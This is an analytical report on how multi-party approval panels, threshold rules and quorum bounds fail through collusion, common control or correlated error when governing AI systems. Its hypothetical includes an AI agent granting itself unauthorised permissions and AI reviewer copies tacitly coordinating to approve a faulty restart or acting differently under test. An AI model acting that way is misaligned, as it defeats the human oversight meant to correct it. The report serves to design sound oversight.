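# Collusion assumptions in multi-party AI governance: which governors are presumed honest, and how the presumption fails

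## Governors, trust assumptions and what counts as collusion

A multi-party governance design is a set of rules that divides authority over a decision among several people, organisations or machines, so that none of them can make it alone. Banks, armies and accounting departments have long worked under such rules. Researchers now propose them for deciding whether a developer may release a model, what an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools instead of only answering questions) may do without permission, and whether an AI system that misbehaved may run again. Such a design works only if enough of the parties do their jobs and they do not all fail together.

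The simplest version is two-person control, which the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as continuous surveillance and control of material by at least two authorised people, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure and each familiar with the security requirements. A guard who watches a colleague open the vault but doesn't know the correct procedure does not count. The definition doesn't require the two people to be independent of each other, so a married couple could qualify, as could two people who owe money to the same person.

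Computer security researchers adopted the idea in the 1970s under the name "separation of privilege". A lock that needs two keys is more secure than a lock that needs one, because the owner can give the keys to different people, programs or organisations, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. Safe-deposit boxes work this way, and so do nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command. Accountants divide the steps of a payment in the same way. One clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it and a different clerk issues the cheque, so a thief on the staff needs two accomplices.

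The argument depends on only one keyholder failing. A second key adds little protection if the same accident affects both holders, the same lie deceives them, or they have agreed to turn their keys together.

### Governors, and what a design assumes about them

In this report, a governor is any person, organisation, state or AI system whose approval or veto affects what a governed AI system may do. The term covers both a safety officer with a veto and a monitoring program that can block an agent's command before it runs.

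In a hypothetical case, a developer runs an AI agent that maintains the computer systems of several hospitals. A monitoring program catches the agent giving itself permissions that nobody granted, and halts it. The agent may restart only if three of five governors approve: a manager at the developer, the developer's safety lead, an outside auditor, an officer of the regulator, and an AI reviewer, a second model that reads the agent's logs and the proposed repair. All five have a duty to approve the restart only if somebody has found and fixed the fault.

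This is k-of-n approval with k = 3 and n = 5: the action goes ahead once k of the n governors approve. Threshold signing can build this rule into a cryptographic key. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of AI agents that transact on public ledgers, describes threshold and multi-party signing as a protection against the theft of a single key, which is a serious risk there because nobody can reverse a completed transaction. The survey also lists collusion among agents as a threat, but threshold signing doesn't protect against colluders who together hold k shares of the key.

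The five governors can make two kinds of error. A wrongful approval occurs when three of them approve although the fault is still there, and a wrongful refusal occurs when three refuse a sound repair and needlessly leave the hospitals without their agent. The corresponding terms in distributed computing, the study of how separate machines reach joint decisions, are failures of "safety" and of "liveness", though "safety" in that sense has no particular connection to AI. Raising k makes wrongful approval harder and wrongful refusal easier. Both risks appear in a standard control from NIST's security catalogue, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*. Under that control, organisations should consider rotating the duty of approval among people to reduce the risk of collusion, and should weigh the risk of requiring two approvals where public or environmental safety needs an immediate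 response.

An honest governor follows its assigned role, though it may be mistaken or deceived. A Byzantine governor may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different parties. The name comes from a thought experiment about generals who must agree on a plan of attack while traitors among them send conflicting messages. In the restart case, a Byzantine auditor might tell the safety lead that the fault remains and tell the regulator's officer that the logs are clean. The term covers malfunction as well as malice, so an AI reviewer counts as Byzantine if it is broken or if an intruder has taken it over. A designer who can handle this worst case doesn't need to guess at motives.

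A trust assumption is a statement about the governors that must be true for a design to work but that the design does not enforce. Under the three-of-five rule, software can refuse to restart the agent on two approvals. But the rule also depends on something like "no three governors will approve while the fault remains", which no software checks. Such an assumption has two parts that are easy to confuse: how many governors are honest, and whether their failures are linked. A safe threshold can be calculated from the number of honest governors, but someone has to supply that number.

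### A definition of collusion

There is no generally accepted definition of collusion. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) write that it usually means secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others, and that classic cases also break a law, rule or ethical standard. For AI systems, they use the term more broadly to mean unwanted cooperation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines it more narrowly as secret collaboration between AI agents that circumvents the rules or intended objectives of a system's designer and benefits the colluders at others' expense. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) uses the term for autonomous agents that cooperate "in an undesired manner".

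Governors have duties, and these determine whether coordination between them is undesired. Governors collude when they coordinate, openly or tacitly, to reach a decision that their separate duties forbid. For two governors, this definition requires separateness (no single party can determine both their decisions), dependence (what each does depends on what it knows or expects the other to do) and breach (each would have had to decide otherwise if it had followed its role on the evidence it had). The definition covers wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals. For example, three governors collude if they coordinate to block a sound restart because they want the hospitals to switch to a rival product.

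This definition doesn't require secrecy, so governors who publicly announced that they would approve a broken agent would still be colluding. It doesn't require discussion either. Economists have long recognised tacit collusion, in which firms watch one another's prices and stop undercutting without discussing it. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, which began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across non-monopoly markets. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their pricing to collude, and they note that software can learn such a strategy even when its developers don't intend it.

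Intent is harder to drop from the definition, because in ordinary speech colluders mean to collude. But recent writers on AI mostly doubt that one can wait for proof of it. Hammond and colleagues think it hard to ascribe any intent to collude to simple systems such as trading algorithms. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) goes further, arguing that intent in the traditional sense may be impossible to ascribe to AI agents, and that observers may not notice collusion through non-human channels, let alone distinguish tacit from explicit collusion. A definition that required intent would largely exempt the AI reviewer but still cover the manager and the auditor. The dependence condition can partly replace intent without requiring evidence of anyone's mental state. It tests whether a governor would still have approved had it expected its partner to refuse, and when the governor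 is software, one can sometimes run that experiment.

### Four things that look like collusion

Suppose the hospital agent restarts while the fault remains, because the manager, the safety lead and the auditor approved the restart. The record contains only their three approvals.

The three governors may have colluded. They all lose money or standing while the agent is off, each would be afraid to approve alone, and they agree over lunch to approve together.

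Or the chief executive may have decided for all three. She can dismiss the manager and the safety lead and end the auditor's contract, and she let each of them know separately what she expected. This is common control, in which one party can determine the decisions of nominally separate governors. The three may never have spoken to each other. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* treats centralised control as one form of explicit collusion. That is fair as an everyday description, but it obscures the remedy, because punishing the three for conspiring does nothing about the chief executive's power to replace them.

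But they may have judged honestly and made the same mistake, because all three relied on one testing tool that misses this kind of fault. Correlated error means that honest governors are wrong together more often than they would be if they judged independently. If two governors each err in 10% of cases, independently, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If both are wrong in 6% of cases, their errors are correlated, and the second approval adds much less protection than its designer supposed.

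Deception looks the same from outside as a shared blind spot. The agent, or an engineer who wants the matter closed, alters the logs, and three honest governors approve on false evidence. The difference is that someone caused the error deliberately and will cause another when the governors learn to spot this one.

In another, innocent version, the three met openly, compared their evidence, argued, and recorded in the minutes their joint conclusion that the repair was sound. They were wrong, but their duties did not forbid them to confer, so this is legitimate coordination with a bad outcome.

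| What happened | Who gains | Must the governors communicate with one another? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | The colluding governors, at the cost of the people they had a duty to protect | No, though it makes collusion easier | Penalties, rewards for informers, rotation of duties, limits on private channels |
| Common control | The controlling party | No; each needs only to know what the controller wants | Separate ownership, appointment and funding, or counting the controlled governors as one |
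| Correlated error | Nobody by design, though somebody may profit by luck | No | Different evidence, methods and models |
| Deception of honest governors | The deceiver | No | Direct access to original evidence, records that nobody can alter unnoticed |
| Legitimate coordination | The people whom the design protects | Yes, on the record | Minutes, and a real chance to dissent |

The last column shows why the distinctions matter. Rotating the approvers breaks up a private arrangement between two of them, but they still share the same testing tool. Keeping the governors apart makes it harder for them to strike a bargain, but it also stops the auditor from hearing the safety lead's doubts. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* aims to classify the mechanisms people have used against collusion and translate them into interventions on AI agents. This approach is sensible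 as long as collusion caused the failure.

### Hard cases

Suppose the auditor has delegated its work to a copy of the model that serves as AI reviewer, and both copies approve without communicating. The most likely explanation is correlated error, where a shared blind spot leads both to approve. Hammond and colleagues point out that two decisions cannot become correlated without some transfer of information between the systems behind them, but that the correlation may come from a common cause or process rather than from messages. Shared training would be one such cause.

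Similar AI agents on an approval panel might also coordinate without communicating. Some decision theorists hold that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should expect the copy to probably make the same choice, and should therefore pick the option that is best if both take it. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality in 1983. Hammond and colleagues discuss it as something that might keep similar AI agents out of conflict, but it would be unwelcome on an approval panel. Suppose two copies both want the restart, but each fears being caught as the only approver of a bad repair. Each could approve because it expects the other to. This would satisfy the dependence condition, and there would be no channel to monitor.

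To check whether a copy approved the restart by mistake or by coordinating with its partner, one could tell it that the partner is an unrelated model that will refuse. If the copy still approves, it was probably just wrong, but if it switches to refusal, it was coordinating. The test is imperfect because the model may suspect it is being tested, and because a copy that wants the restart and has nothing to lose from being outvoted will approve either way. Two such copies are dishonest without coordinating, a case the definition handles a little awkwardly. This does not affect the number of honest governors, since neither copy is one.

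Board members who always vote together are a more familiar worry. Suppose the manager and the safety lead have voted the same way on all forty requests. This may not indicate collusion, since two honest governors would also agree every time if every repair was sound and the evidence plain. Their agreement is more informative where the evidence was divided, especially if both turned out to be wrong. Now suppose they have a standing pact to vote alike, with the manager's view prevailing. As long as the pact produces correct decisions, they are not colluding, because their duties forbade none of those decisions. But if their role includes judging for themselves, they are no longer honest in the technical sense, and the panel's five votes have reflected only four independent judgements since the pact began. Collusion starts when they first approve a request whose flaw both can see.

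In the last case, rival AI developers openly agree to slow development, with no panel involved. Hammond and colleagues call markets the quintessential setting for collusion among parties with mixed motives, because market efficiency comes from competition and competitors can gain at a third party's expense by suspending it. The slowdown fits that description fairly well, since each firm saves what it would have spent to keep up and customers wait longer for better products. Defenders of the agreement are concerned with a different third party, the public, which bears the risk of a race. They would add that a firm that slows down alone just loses its place to the others.

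A public agreement among firms to slow down can still be collusion, since a cartel can publish its quotas too. Whether it is depends on what the firms owe. The agreement breaches a duty to compete for customers, but it fulfils a duty to hold systems back until they pass some test, if a public authority has given the firms that duty. When a firm has both duties, a legislature or a competition authority has to rank them, because the ranking can't be derived from a definition of collusion. It would still matter a good deal whether somebody other than the firms decides when the slowdown ends, and whether the firms keep prices out of the talks. The agreement's main risk as a form of governance is wrongful refusal, which delays useful systems. The firms are poorly placed to judge that harm because they do not bear all of it.

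### Collusion as a property of permissions

A different approach examines what the parties have permission to do and ignores their conduct. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, starts from least privilege, the old security principle that each user or program should hold only the permissions its task requires. Parisel objects that AI agents can combine permissions that look harmless individually. His answer includes a "collusion predicate", a formal test that returns true or false for any group of two or more agents.

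The test needs a map of which agents can influence which others. Agent U can influence agent V if U can write to a resource that V reads, or if the two have a direct communication link, provided that their powers are far enough apart. Parisel measures the distance between two actions by where their resources sit in the organisation chart. If the smallest unit that contains both resources is at depth D, the distance is 2^−(2D+1), multiplied by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. In his worked example, a finance report and an engineering deployment policy both fall under "Operations", at depth 1, so the distance is 1/8 × 1.75, or 0.21875. The influence of U on V is the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read or, for a direct link, between any of their actions. The map includes this influence only if it reaches a threshold chosen by the security policy's owner.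 Agents can also influence others indirectly, through a chain of agents.

A group counts as colluding if it contains two distinct agents U and V that satisfy any of these clauses:

- U's approval can release something that V has access to, and U can influence V (authorization composition).
- U's approval can release something that V has access to, and V can influence U (decision manipulation).
- U can influence V, and between them they reach two domains that policy requires to stay apart (cross-domain exposure).

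In the worked example, one agent files evidence in a review queue, and a second agent reads the queue and decides whether to release a resource to the first. Each agent stays within its individual limit on authority, but the pair is still positive for decision manipulation because the first agent can influence the second, which decides its request.

The predicate detects opportunity, so "collusion" is too strong a name for it. Parisel is explicit that a positive result marks a configuration for review and does not establish malicious intent or show that anyone carried anything out. In the restart case, the hospital agent writes the logs, and the AI reviewer reads them and has a vote on releasing the agent. If that vote is recorded as a power of release and the threshold is low enough, the pair is positive, though both may be behaving perfectly. Much ordinary review has the same structure,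 because reviewers read what applicants submit. The scheme also cannot exactly represent a three-of-five rule, because its power of release links one agent to another and does not depend on two more votes.

The predicate is also narrower than it first appears, because every clause requires a path of influence between distinct agents. Separately authorised powers do not satisfy it merely by coexisting. The two silent copies have no link or shared resource, so they do not satisfy it, whether they share a blind spot or coordinate through reasoning alone. The three people at lunch do not satisfy it either, unless the catalogue of permissions includes the lunch.

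Parisel illustrates the screening with one invented enterprise and leaves its precision to future work, so nobody yet knows how many of the cases it flags would merit investigation. The screening is practical because it needs no evidence of conduct. A designer could run it as soon as the five governors are listed, before any of them has voted.

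## How many governors must be honest

After listing the hospital agent's five governors, the designer chooses k, the number of approvals a restart needs. Under k-of-n approval, k dishonest governors can approve anything without anyone else's vote. It takes n−k+1 of them to block anything, because their refusal leaves only k−1 governors, one short of the threshold.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Dishonest governors who can force an approval | Dishonest governors who can force a refusal | Dishonest governors the rule withstands in both directions |
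|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

A wrong vote affects the count equally whether the governor was deceived or corrupt, so f denotes the number of governors whose votes may be wrong for any reason. The derivations assume that all the others judge correctly.

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to build such a rule into a cryptographic key, so that it doesn't depend on a clerk to count votes. For k = 3, the owner of the key draws a random parabola whose height at zero is the key, and gives each governor one other point on it. Any three points determine the parabola. Any two are consistent with every possible value of the key, so two governors who pool their points learn nothing about it. (For general k the curve is a polynomial of degree k−1, and the arithmetic is modular.) Shamir singled out the case n = 2k−1, which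 for k = 3 is three of five. The governors can then recover the key even if two points are lost, while a thief who has seen two of the remaining three cannot.

Shamir gave the example of a company that signs its cheques digitally. The company could give every executive the whole key, which is convenient but easy to misuse, or require all of them to sign each cheque, which is safe but inconvenient. The standard compromise is to require three signatures. Shamir also noted that if members of a group suspect one another, giving each of them a veto can paralyse the group.

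### Why 2f+1

Suppose n governors vote, approval takes k votes, and the result should be right even if any f governors vote wrongly. To prevent a wrongful approval, k must be at least f+1, so that the f cannot reach it alone. To prevent a wrongful refusal, k can be at most n−f, so that the other governors can reach it without them. Some k satisfies both conditions only if f+1 ≤ n−f, or n ≥ 2f+1. It takes three governors to withstand one wrong vote, five to withstand two and seven to withstand three. Six governors can still withstand only two. When n is exactly 2f+1, a bare majority is the only rule that prevents both errors, as Zanolini (2026) points out in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*.

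A more sophisticated rule than counting votes doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that two of four governors may be wrong, and that two approve a repair and two refuse it. The repair may be sound and the refusers lying, or it may be faulty and the approvers lying. The votes are the same in both cases, so any rule that depends only on the votes gives the wrong answer in one of them.

One honest governor is enough when a correct verdict comes with a proof that anyone can check. If at most f governors are dishonest, any group of f+1 includes an honest one who can produce the proof. Zanolini calls such checks self-verifying, and checking a digital signature is a good example. But governors can seldom prove in this way that a fault in an AI agent is gone.

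The lopsided rows of the table are useful when one kind of wrong vote does more harm than the other. To withstand *a* wrong approvals and *r* wrong refusals, the threshold *k* must satisfy *a*+1 ≤ *k* ≤ *n*−*r*, so *n* ≥ *a*+*r*+1. Five governors with *k* = 4 withstand three wrong approvals and one wrong refusal. That is a reasonable trade if a bad restart could kill patients and a delay only sends nurses back to paper, but a poor one if the hospitals cannot run without the agent.

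### Governors who tell different parties different things

So far every governor has cast one vote and one honest counter has added them up. Suppose instead that two hospital sites are choosing between repairs A and B, and each site starts a repair once it has received three approvals for it. Either repair is fine alone, but using both would corrupt the shared patient records. The manager and the safety lead prefer A, while the regulator's officer and the AI reviewer prefer B. All four are honest and disagree only about which repair is better. The auditor tells one site "A" and the other "B", so each site has three approvals and they start different repairs. A single liar can therefore defeat the three-approval rule, which withstood two liars when one honest counter added up the votes.

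A quorum is a group of governors whose approval suffices. The two sites acted on quorums of three that had only the auditor in common. Quorums should instead be large enough that any two share an honest governor, who will not approve both versions. Two quorums of size q, drawn from n governors, share at least 2q−n members. If up to f governors may lie, this overlap must be at least f+1 to guarantee that it includes an honest one. But f governors may never answer, so no site can require more than n−f approvals. Setting q to this maximum gives an overlap of at least 2(n−f)−n = n−2f, and n−2f ≥ f+1 means n ≥ 3f+1.

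A quorum of four protects the hospital panel against one liar, because any two groups of four out of five governors share at least three members, at least two of them honest. It doesn't protect against two liars, who could stay silent and leave three governors, one short of a quorum. Withstanding two liars would take seven governors and quorums of five. Large quorums only prevent the two versions from both starting. If honest governors are split between the versions, getting them to settle on one takes further rounds of voting.

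In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease derived the bound of 3f+1 for a commander who sends an order to lieutenants by messenger, when up to f of these generals, including the commander, may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and it must be the commander's order if the commander is loyal. This is impossible with three generals and one traitor. Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, and the second, a traitor, tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first must attack, because the commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders the first to attack and the second to retreat. The second truthfully reports "retreat". The first has received the same messages as before, so he attacks. By the same reasoning, the second obeys his own order and retreats, so the two loyal lieutenants do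 not obey the same order.

To extend the result, Lamport and his colleagues supposed that 3m generals could cope with m traitors. Three generals could then each play the parts of m of them, and one traitor among the three would amount to m traitors among the 3m. The three could therefore cope with one traitor, which had just been shown to be impossible. Four generals can cope with one traitor, because each lieutenant passes on what he heard and all three follow the majority of the same three reports. Lamport and his colleagues warned readers to be very suspicious of such informal reasoning, since they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results, and referred them to a rigorous proof elsewhere.

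With unforgeable signatures, loyal generals can agree whatever the number of traitors, as Lamport and colleagues showed, because a commander who signs two contradictory orders proves his own treachery. But their solution requires a loyal general to know when a message is missing, which in practice means setting deadlines. If an honest governor can take arbitrarily long to reply, a site cannot distinguish it from a dishonest one that stays silent, and the overlap argument still requires 3f+1 governors even when everyone signs. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, found a higher requirement for unsigned records. Someone who later asks a quorum what the panel decided needs f+1 honest answers from the overlap to outnumber up to f false ones, so the overlap must contain 2f+1 governors and n must be at least 4f+1.

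| Situation | Governors needed to withstand f | f = 1 | f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct verdict carries proof that anyone can check | f+1 | 2 | 3 |
| A factual yes-or-no question, with one honest counter | 2f+1 | 3 | 5 |
| Governors can tell different parties different things, with no deadlines | 3f+1 | 4 | 7 |
| The same, and parties must rely on unsigned records | 4f+1 | 5 | 9 |

An approval panel can often work with 2f+1 governors because it can show all its members the same document, set a deadline and keep one public tally. Zanolini does this for payments with a gateway, a program that receives one copy of the proposed action, forwards it to every monitor and executes it if enough of them approve. His analysis excludes a compromised gateway. The design therefore needs f fewer governors, but it must also presume that the gateway is honest, and the governors can't outvote it.

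Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness. Lamport and his colleagues note that if a faulty radar feeds false readings into a missile defence system, a solution to the Byzantine generals problem ensures only that all the computers use the same false readings.

The same two fractions, a half and a third, appear in secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result from private inputs without showing them to one another. The five governors could count a secret ballot this way. If cheaters follow the protocol but pool what they see, perfect secrecy needs an honest majority. If cheaters may also break the protocol, they must make up less than a third of the parties. *The Round Complexity of Perfect MPC with Active Security and Optimal Resiliency*, by Applebaum, Kachlon and Patra, credits this result to Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson in 1988. The five governors' ballot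 can therefore withstand two members who compare notes, but only one who might also send false messages.

### Lists instead of head counts

All these results assume that any f governors may fail, but never more than f. This threshold treats every pair of governors alike, though on real panels some pairs are more likely to fail together than others. The manager and the safety lead have the same employer, so they are much more likely to fail together than the safety lead and the regulator's officer are.

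Malkhi and Reiter replaced the number with a list. A fail-prone set is a group of governors that designers accept may all fail at the same time. A fail-prone system is a list of such groups, none contained in another, and the assumption is that everyone who has failed at any given time belongs to a single group on the list. Malkhi and Reiter wanted this because servers under one administration are easier to capture together, and servers with identical software are open to the same break-in. Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer independently arrived at the same object in cryptography and called it an adversary structure.

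The condition that replaces n ≥ 2f+1 is that no two listed sets together contain every governor. As in the four-governor case, if two sets cover everyone, the governors in one can approve while the rest refuse, and nobody can tell from the votes which side has failed. In *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* (2000), Hirt and Maurer proved that perfectly secure computation is possible against cheaters who only pool information exactly when no two sets cover all the parties, and against cheaters who break the protocol exactly when no three do. If the list is "every group of f", these conditions become n > 2f and n > 3f again.

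Suppose the designer of the hospital panel writes down three sets:

- the manager, the safety lead and the AI reviewer, because the developer employs the first two and built the third
- the auditor and the AI reviewer, because the auditor's firm relies on the same model
- the regulator's officer alone

No fixed number of required approvals, k, works for this list. Three governors may wrongly approve together, so k must be at least 4. The same three may wrongly refuse together, leaving only two to approve, so k can be at most 2. Another kind of rule must exist, though, because no two of the listed sets together include the whole panel. One rule that works is to approve when no single listed set contains all the approvers. Under this rule, approval from the manager and the auditor is enough, but approval from the manager, the safety lead and the AI reviewer is not, because all three belong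 to one listed set.

Shamir's secret-sharing scheme can implement this rule, or come close to it. He noted that a company can give its president three points on the curve and each vice-president two, so the president can sign alone if the threshold is three. Here, with the same threshold, the auditor and the officer would get two points each, the manager and the safety lead one each, and the AI reviewer none. No listed set holds more than two points, so whichever set fails, the governors outside it hold at least four. The AI reviewer gets no points because it appears in two of the sets, but it could still advise. For some lists, however, such as one Zanolini draws from a grid of models and evidence sources, no weighted vote works, but a rule based on the sets themselves does.

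If the auditor needs a licence from the regulator, the designer may have to add the set "auditor and officer" to the list. That set and the developer's set of three together contain all five governors, so no rule could then guarantee both correct approvals and correct refusals. Even the original list fails the three-set condition, because its three sets together contain all five governors. With that list, the panel can therefore answer a factual yes-or-no question through one honest counter, but it has no guarantee in the case of the two repairs and the two-faced auditor.

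It sometimes helps to list wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately. The developer's people may be tempted to approve a bad repair but have no reason to block a good one, while an overcautious officer may do the opposite. Zanolini keeps one list of groups that may wrongly approve together and another of groups that may wrongly refuse together. The condition is then that no group from the first list, combined with a group from the second, includes the whole panel. If the officer is the only governor likely to refuse wrongly, the designer can add "auditor and officer" to the approving list and a workable rule still exists. Zanolini attributes the condition to earlier work on replicated databases, and his contribution is applying it to single approvals.

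Lists of possible colluding groups have not replaced thresholds in practice. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (Cachin and Tackmann, 2019) reported that nobody had used non-threshold assumptions, though theorists had studied them for two decades. Size is part of the reason, since two numbers describe a threshold, while a natural list can grow exponentially with the number of parties (Hirt, 2016, *Compact Adversary Structures*). Length is an obstacle for a network of a thousand servers, but five governors have only 32 possible subsets, so the difficulty for a small panel is knowing which groups to list.

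### When participants trust different governors

A single list, or a single f, also depends on everyone involved accepting it. The developer may believe that its own safety lead is incorruptible and suspect the regulator of favouring a rival, while the hospitals may trust the regulator and suspect the safety lead. Under asymmetric trust, each participant has its own list of the groups that may fail.

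Cachin and Tackmann give the condition under which such private lists can coexist. For any two participants, a group that the first thinks may fail, a group that the second thinks may fail, and a group that both think may fail must never together include everyone. If this holds, each participant can have its own quorums, and any two quorums will share somebody whom the two participants have no common reason to doubt. When the lists are identical, this becomes the three-set condition. *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes* (2025) observes that the condition limits how freely anyone can choose whom to distrust, because each list has to be compatible with everyone else's as well as internally consistent.

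Some participants will also be wrong about which failures to expect. Cachin and Tackmann call an honest participant wise if its list allowed for the failures that occurred, and naive if it did not. In their example of five participants, numbers 2 and 4 fail together. Number 3 had allowed for that, but number 1 had assumed that at most one of the others would fail. Number 1 changes a shared record and collects acknowledgements from everyone except number 3, which is enough by its own standards. Number 3 then looks up the record. It consults its own outdated copy and numbers 2 and 4, which falsely report the old version. These three are a quorum by number 3's standards, so it accepts the old version. Its own assumption was right, but it was misled because number 1's was wrong. If the record were a permission that number 1 had just revoked, number 3 would go on treating it as valid. Participants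 with a common list can still be wrong, but they are all right or wrong together. *Symmetry all the way down* (2026) notes that symmetric systems "implicitly assume" that the common system foresaw whatever failures occur.

The payment network Ripple shows that a system may work only if its members agree almost entirely on whom to trust. Each of its validators, the computers that confirm transactions, lists the other validators it believes will not conspire to defraud it. Cachin and Tackmann recount how estimates of the necessary overlap between these lists rose. Early literature put it at 20%, assuming that fewer than a fifth of the validators on any list were faulty. A later independent analysis by Armknecht and colleagues required more than 40%, and then Chase and MacBrough, with the same assumption about faulty validators, required at least 90%. Chase and MacBrough also found a case in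 which the network gets stuck if two validators' lists overlap by less than 99%, which in effect means that everyone needs the same list and that validators' freedom to choose whom to trust was mostly nominal.

### States that fear one another

States are the obvious case of governors with incompatible lists. Aarne and Petrie (2025) work out what such states might agree on in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The proposed technology is a security processor on each AI chip that can prove what the chip has been used for and enforce rules on it. The rules arrive as software updates, which the processor accepts only if the right parties have signed them.

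A state that distrusts the maker of the security processor has reason to fear a hidden back door. One proposal is for two rival blocs each to build a processor to the same specification. Every output passes through both processors, and the device locks if they disagree, so each bloc's processor blocks the other's back door. Aarne and Petrie note that countries outside both blocs can trust the device too, provided they trust the blocs not to collude. They expect this to add perhaps 10% to the price of the chip, compared with 5% for a single mechanism. The part that compares the outputs would still need protection, and they suggest nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc.

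In the terms used here, this is two-of-two approval. It prevents wrongful approval when one bloc is dishonest, but not wrongful refusal, because either bloc can lock the device by making its processor disagree. Withstanding one dishonest bloc in both directions would take a third builder. Outsiders rely on the blocs remaining rivals, and needn't believe that either is honest. If the blocs secretly colluded, outsiders would have no protection.

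#### Who signs the rules

Aarne and Petrie favour a small set of "approvers", major states or groups of states, who must all sign each update to the rules (n-of-n approval). This makes it hard for any group to change the rules for its own benefit. But the most risk-tolerant approver in effect sets the level of caution, because a new restriction needs that approver's signature too. Adding approvers improves protection against abuse, but it slows decisions and probably raises the tolerance for risk.

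Requiring more signatures is the cautious choice only when inaction is safe. In the hospital case, a refusal keeps a suspect agent switched off. Here, a refusal keeps the old rules, so vetoing an update that would ban a newly discovered danger leaves that danger legal.

The main alternative is a supermajority, in which an update needs k of n votes and some states may hold several votes. Aarne and Petrie worry that other states could then collude against any major state that cannot block an update alone. A winning coalition might slow the type of chip or model that one country mainly uses, out of political hostility or to force a leading developer to share its technology. "Collude" is a loose word here, because states that openly vote for their own advantage breach no duty unless the treaty gives them one. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could yet write a technically precise rule against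 measures that disadvantage particular states, and they expect major states to insist on a veto.

The appendix gives the blocking share as n−k votes when an update needs k of n, which is one vote too few. If an update needs 67 of 100 votes, the other 67 can outvote a state that holds 33. The state needs 34, or n−k+1. One vote in a hundred hardly matters, but with few voters the difference decides who has a veto. If two of three blocs must agree, n−k is 1, so the formula would give each bloc a veto it does not have. Elsewhere, the appendix correctly states that when more than half of three approvers must sign, it takes two of them to block approval.

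Asymmetric trust explains why states keep demanding vetoes. A state that fears a coalition of all the others counts "everyone but me" among the groups that may fail, and only a rule that requires its own signature can protect it against that group. If two states hold this fear, the two groups they fear together include every state, and no arrangement can guarantee to both that bad rules will fail and good ones will pass. With vetoes, both can be sure that bad rules will fail, but not that good ones will pass. A state that gives up its veto must therefore believe that some of the others would not join a coalition against it. Aarne and Petrie see one reason why states might give up the veto. A supermajority can restrain a state that is becoming too powerful, and a government unsure whether it or a neighbour will be that state may want such a check.

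#### Expiring rules and double signatures

Vetoes become more dangerous when rules expire. Aarne and Petrie would give each update a limited life, for example three months, after which chips lock unless they receive a new one, so that nobody can keep running old software. A single approver could then threaten to shut down every chip by refusing to sign, and an approver that had secretly escaped the controls on its own chips would benefit from the shutdown. To prevent this, they would let some fraction of approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules.

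A few dishonest approvers could join the others in signing a stricter update, then secretly sign an extension of the old rules and keep using those in their own data centres. If an extension needs e signatures from n approvers, f dishonest approvers cannot produce one alone as long as e is at least f+1, and they cannot prevent one as long as e is at most n−f. Meeting both conditions requires at least 2f+1 approvers. With three blocs, requiring two signatures protects against one dishonest bloc. Letting a single approver extend the rules, which Aarne and Petrie mention as the simplest option, would leave the other blocs open to this trick.

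Aarne and Petrie also discuss technical defences. Chips could report which rules they are running, though an owner could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Alternatively, each approver's signing key could be kept in a device that numbers every signature, which would make two conflicting signatures impossible, but they leave the details to further research. Another approach would soften the lock-out by having chips whose rules expire fall back to a permanent baseline that allows ordinary uses but forbids frontier research. Losing a vote would then do less harm, and more states might accept k-of-n rules. But they consider the baseline very hard to build in early versions, and they doubt that a major state would accept indefinite exclusion from frontier research.

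### Where f comes from

Each result above shows that the rule works if a condition holds, either that at most f governors fail or that the failures fall inside a listed set. None gives any reason to believe that the condition holds. Malkhi and Reiter describe their list as representing an assumption, and in the model used by Cachin and Tackmann, only an observer outside the system knows which participants have failed.

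The theorems can mislead a designer who wants a larger margin. If each governor had a 10% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others, the chance that three or more of five were dishonest would be 0.86%. With seven governors, the chance that four or more were dishonest would be 0.27%. But if there is also a 5% chance that one person can dictate every vote, the panel fails at least 5% of the time, whether it has five governors, seven or seventy, even though the nominal value of f rises with the size of the panel.

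The number of dishonest governors, f, can change after the panel starts work. A governor who was honest when appointed may later be offered a bribe, and if the rules publish the threshold, a briber knows how many governors to pay. Evidence for a particular value of f therefore has to come from facts about the governors, such as who appoints and pays them, what they read before they vote and what they stand to gain.

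## Whom published AI governance designs presume honest

A designer who needs a value for f has to presume somebody honest. Several researchers who published designs in 2026 state whom they presume honest, and *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) has one of the longer lists. Ruan and Zhang propose a system of government for AI agents with different owners that do business with one another on the open internet. The agents vote on rules, and each rule they pass becomes a smart contract, a program on a public blockchain that anyone can read. Software carries out the work within those contracts, humans judge disputes, and the owner of the agent at fault bears the penalty. Ruan (2026) had already argued in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* that existing frameworks let an agent plan, carry out and evaluate its own work, and that institutions should enforce a separation of power to remedy this.

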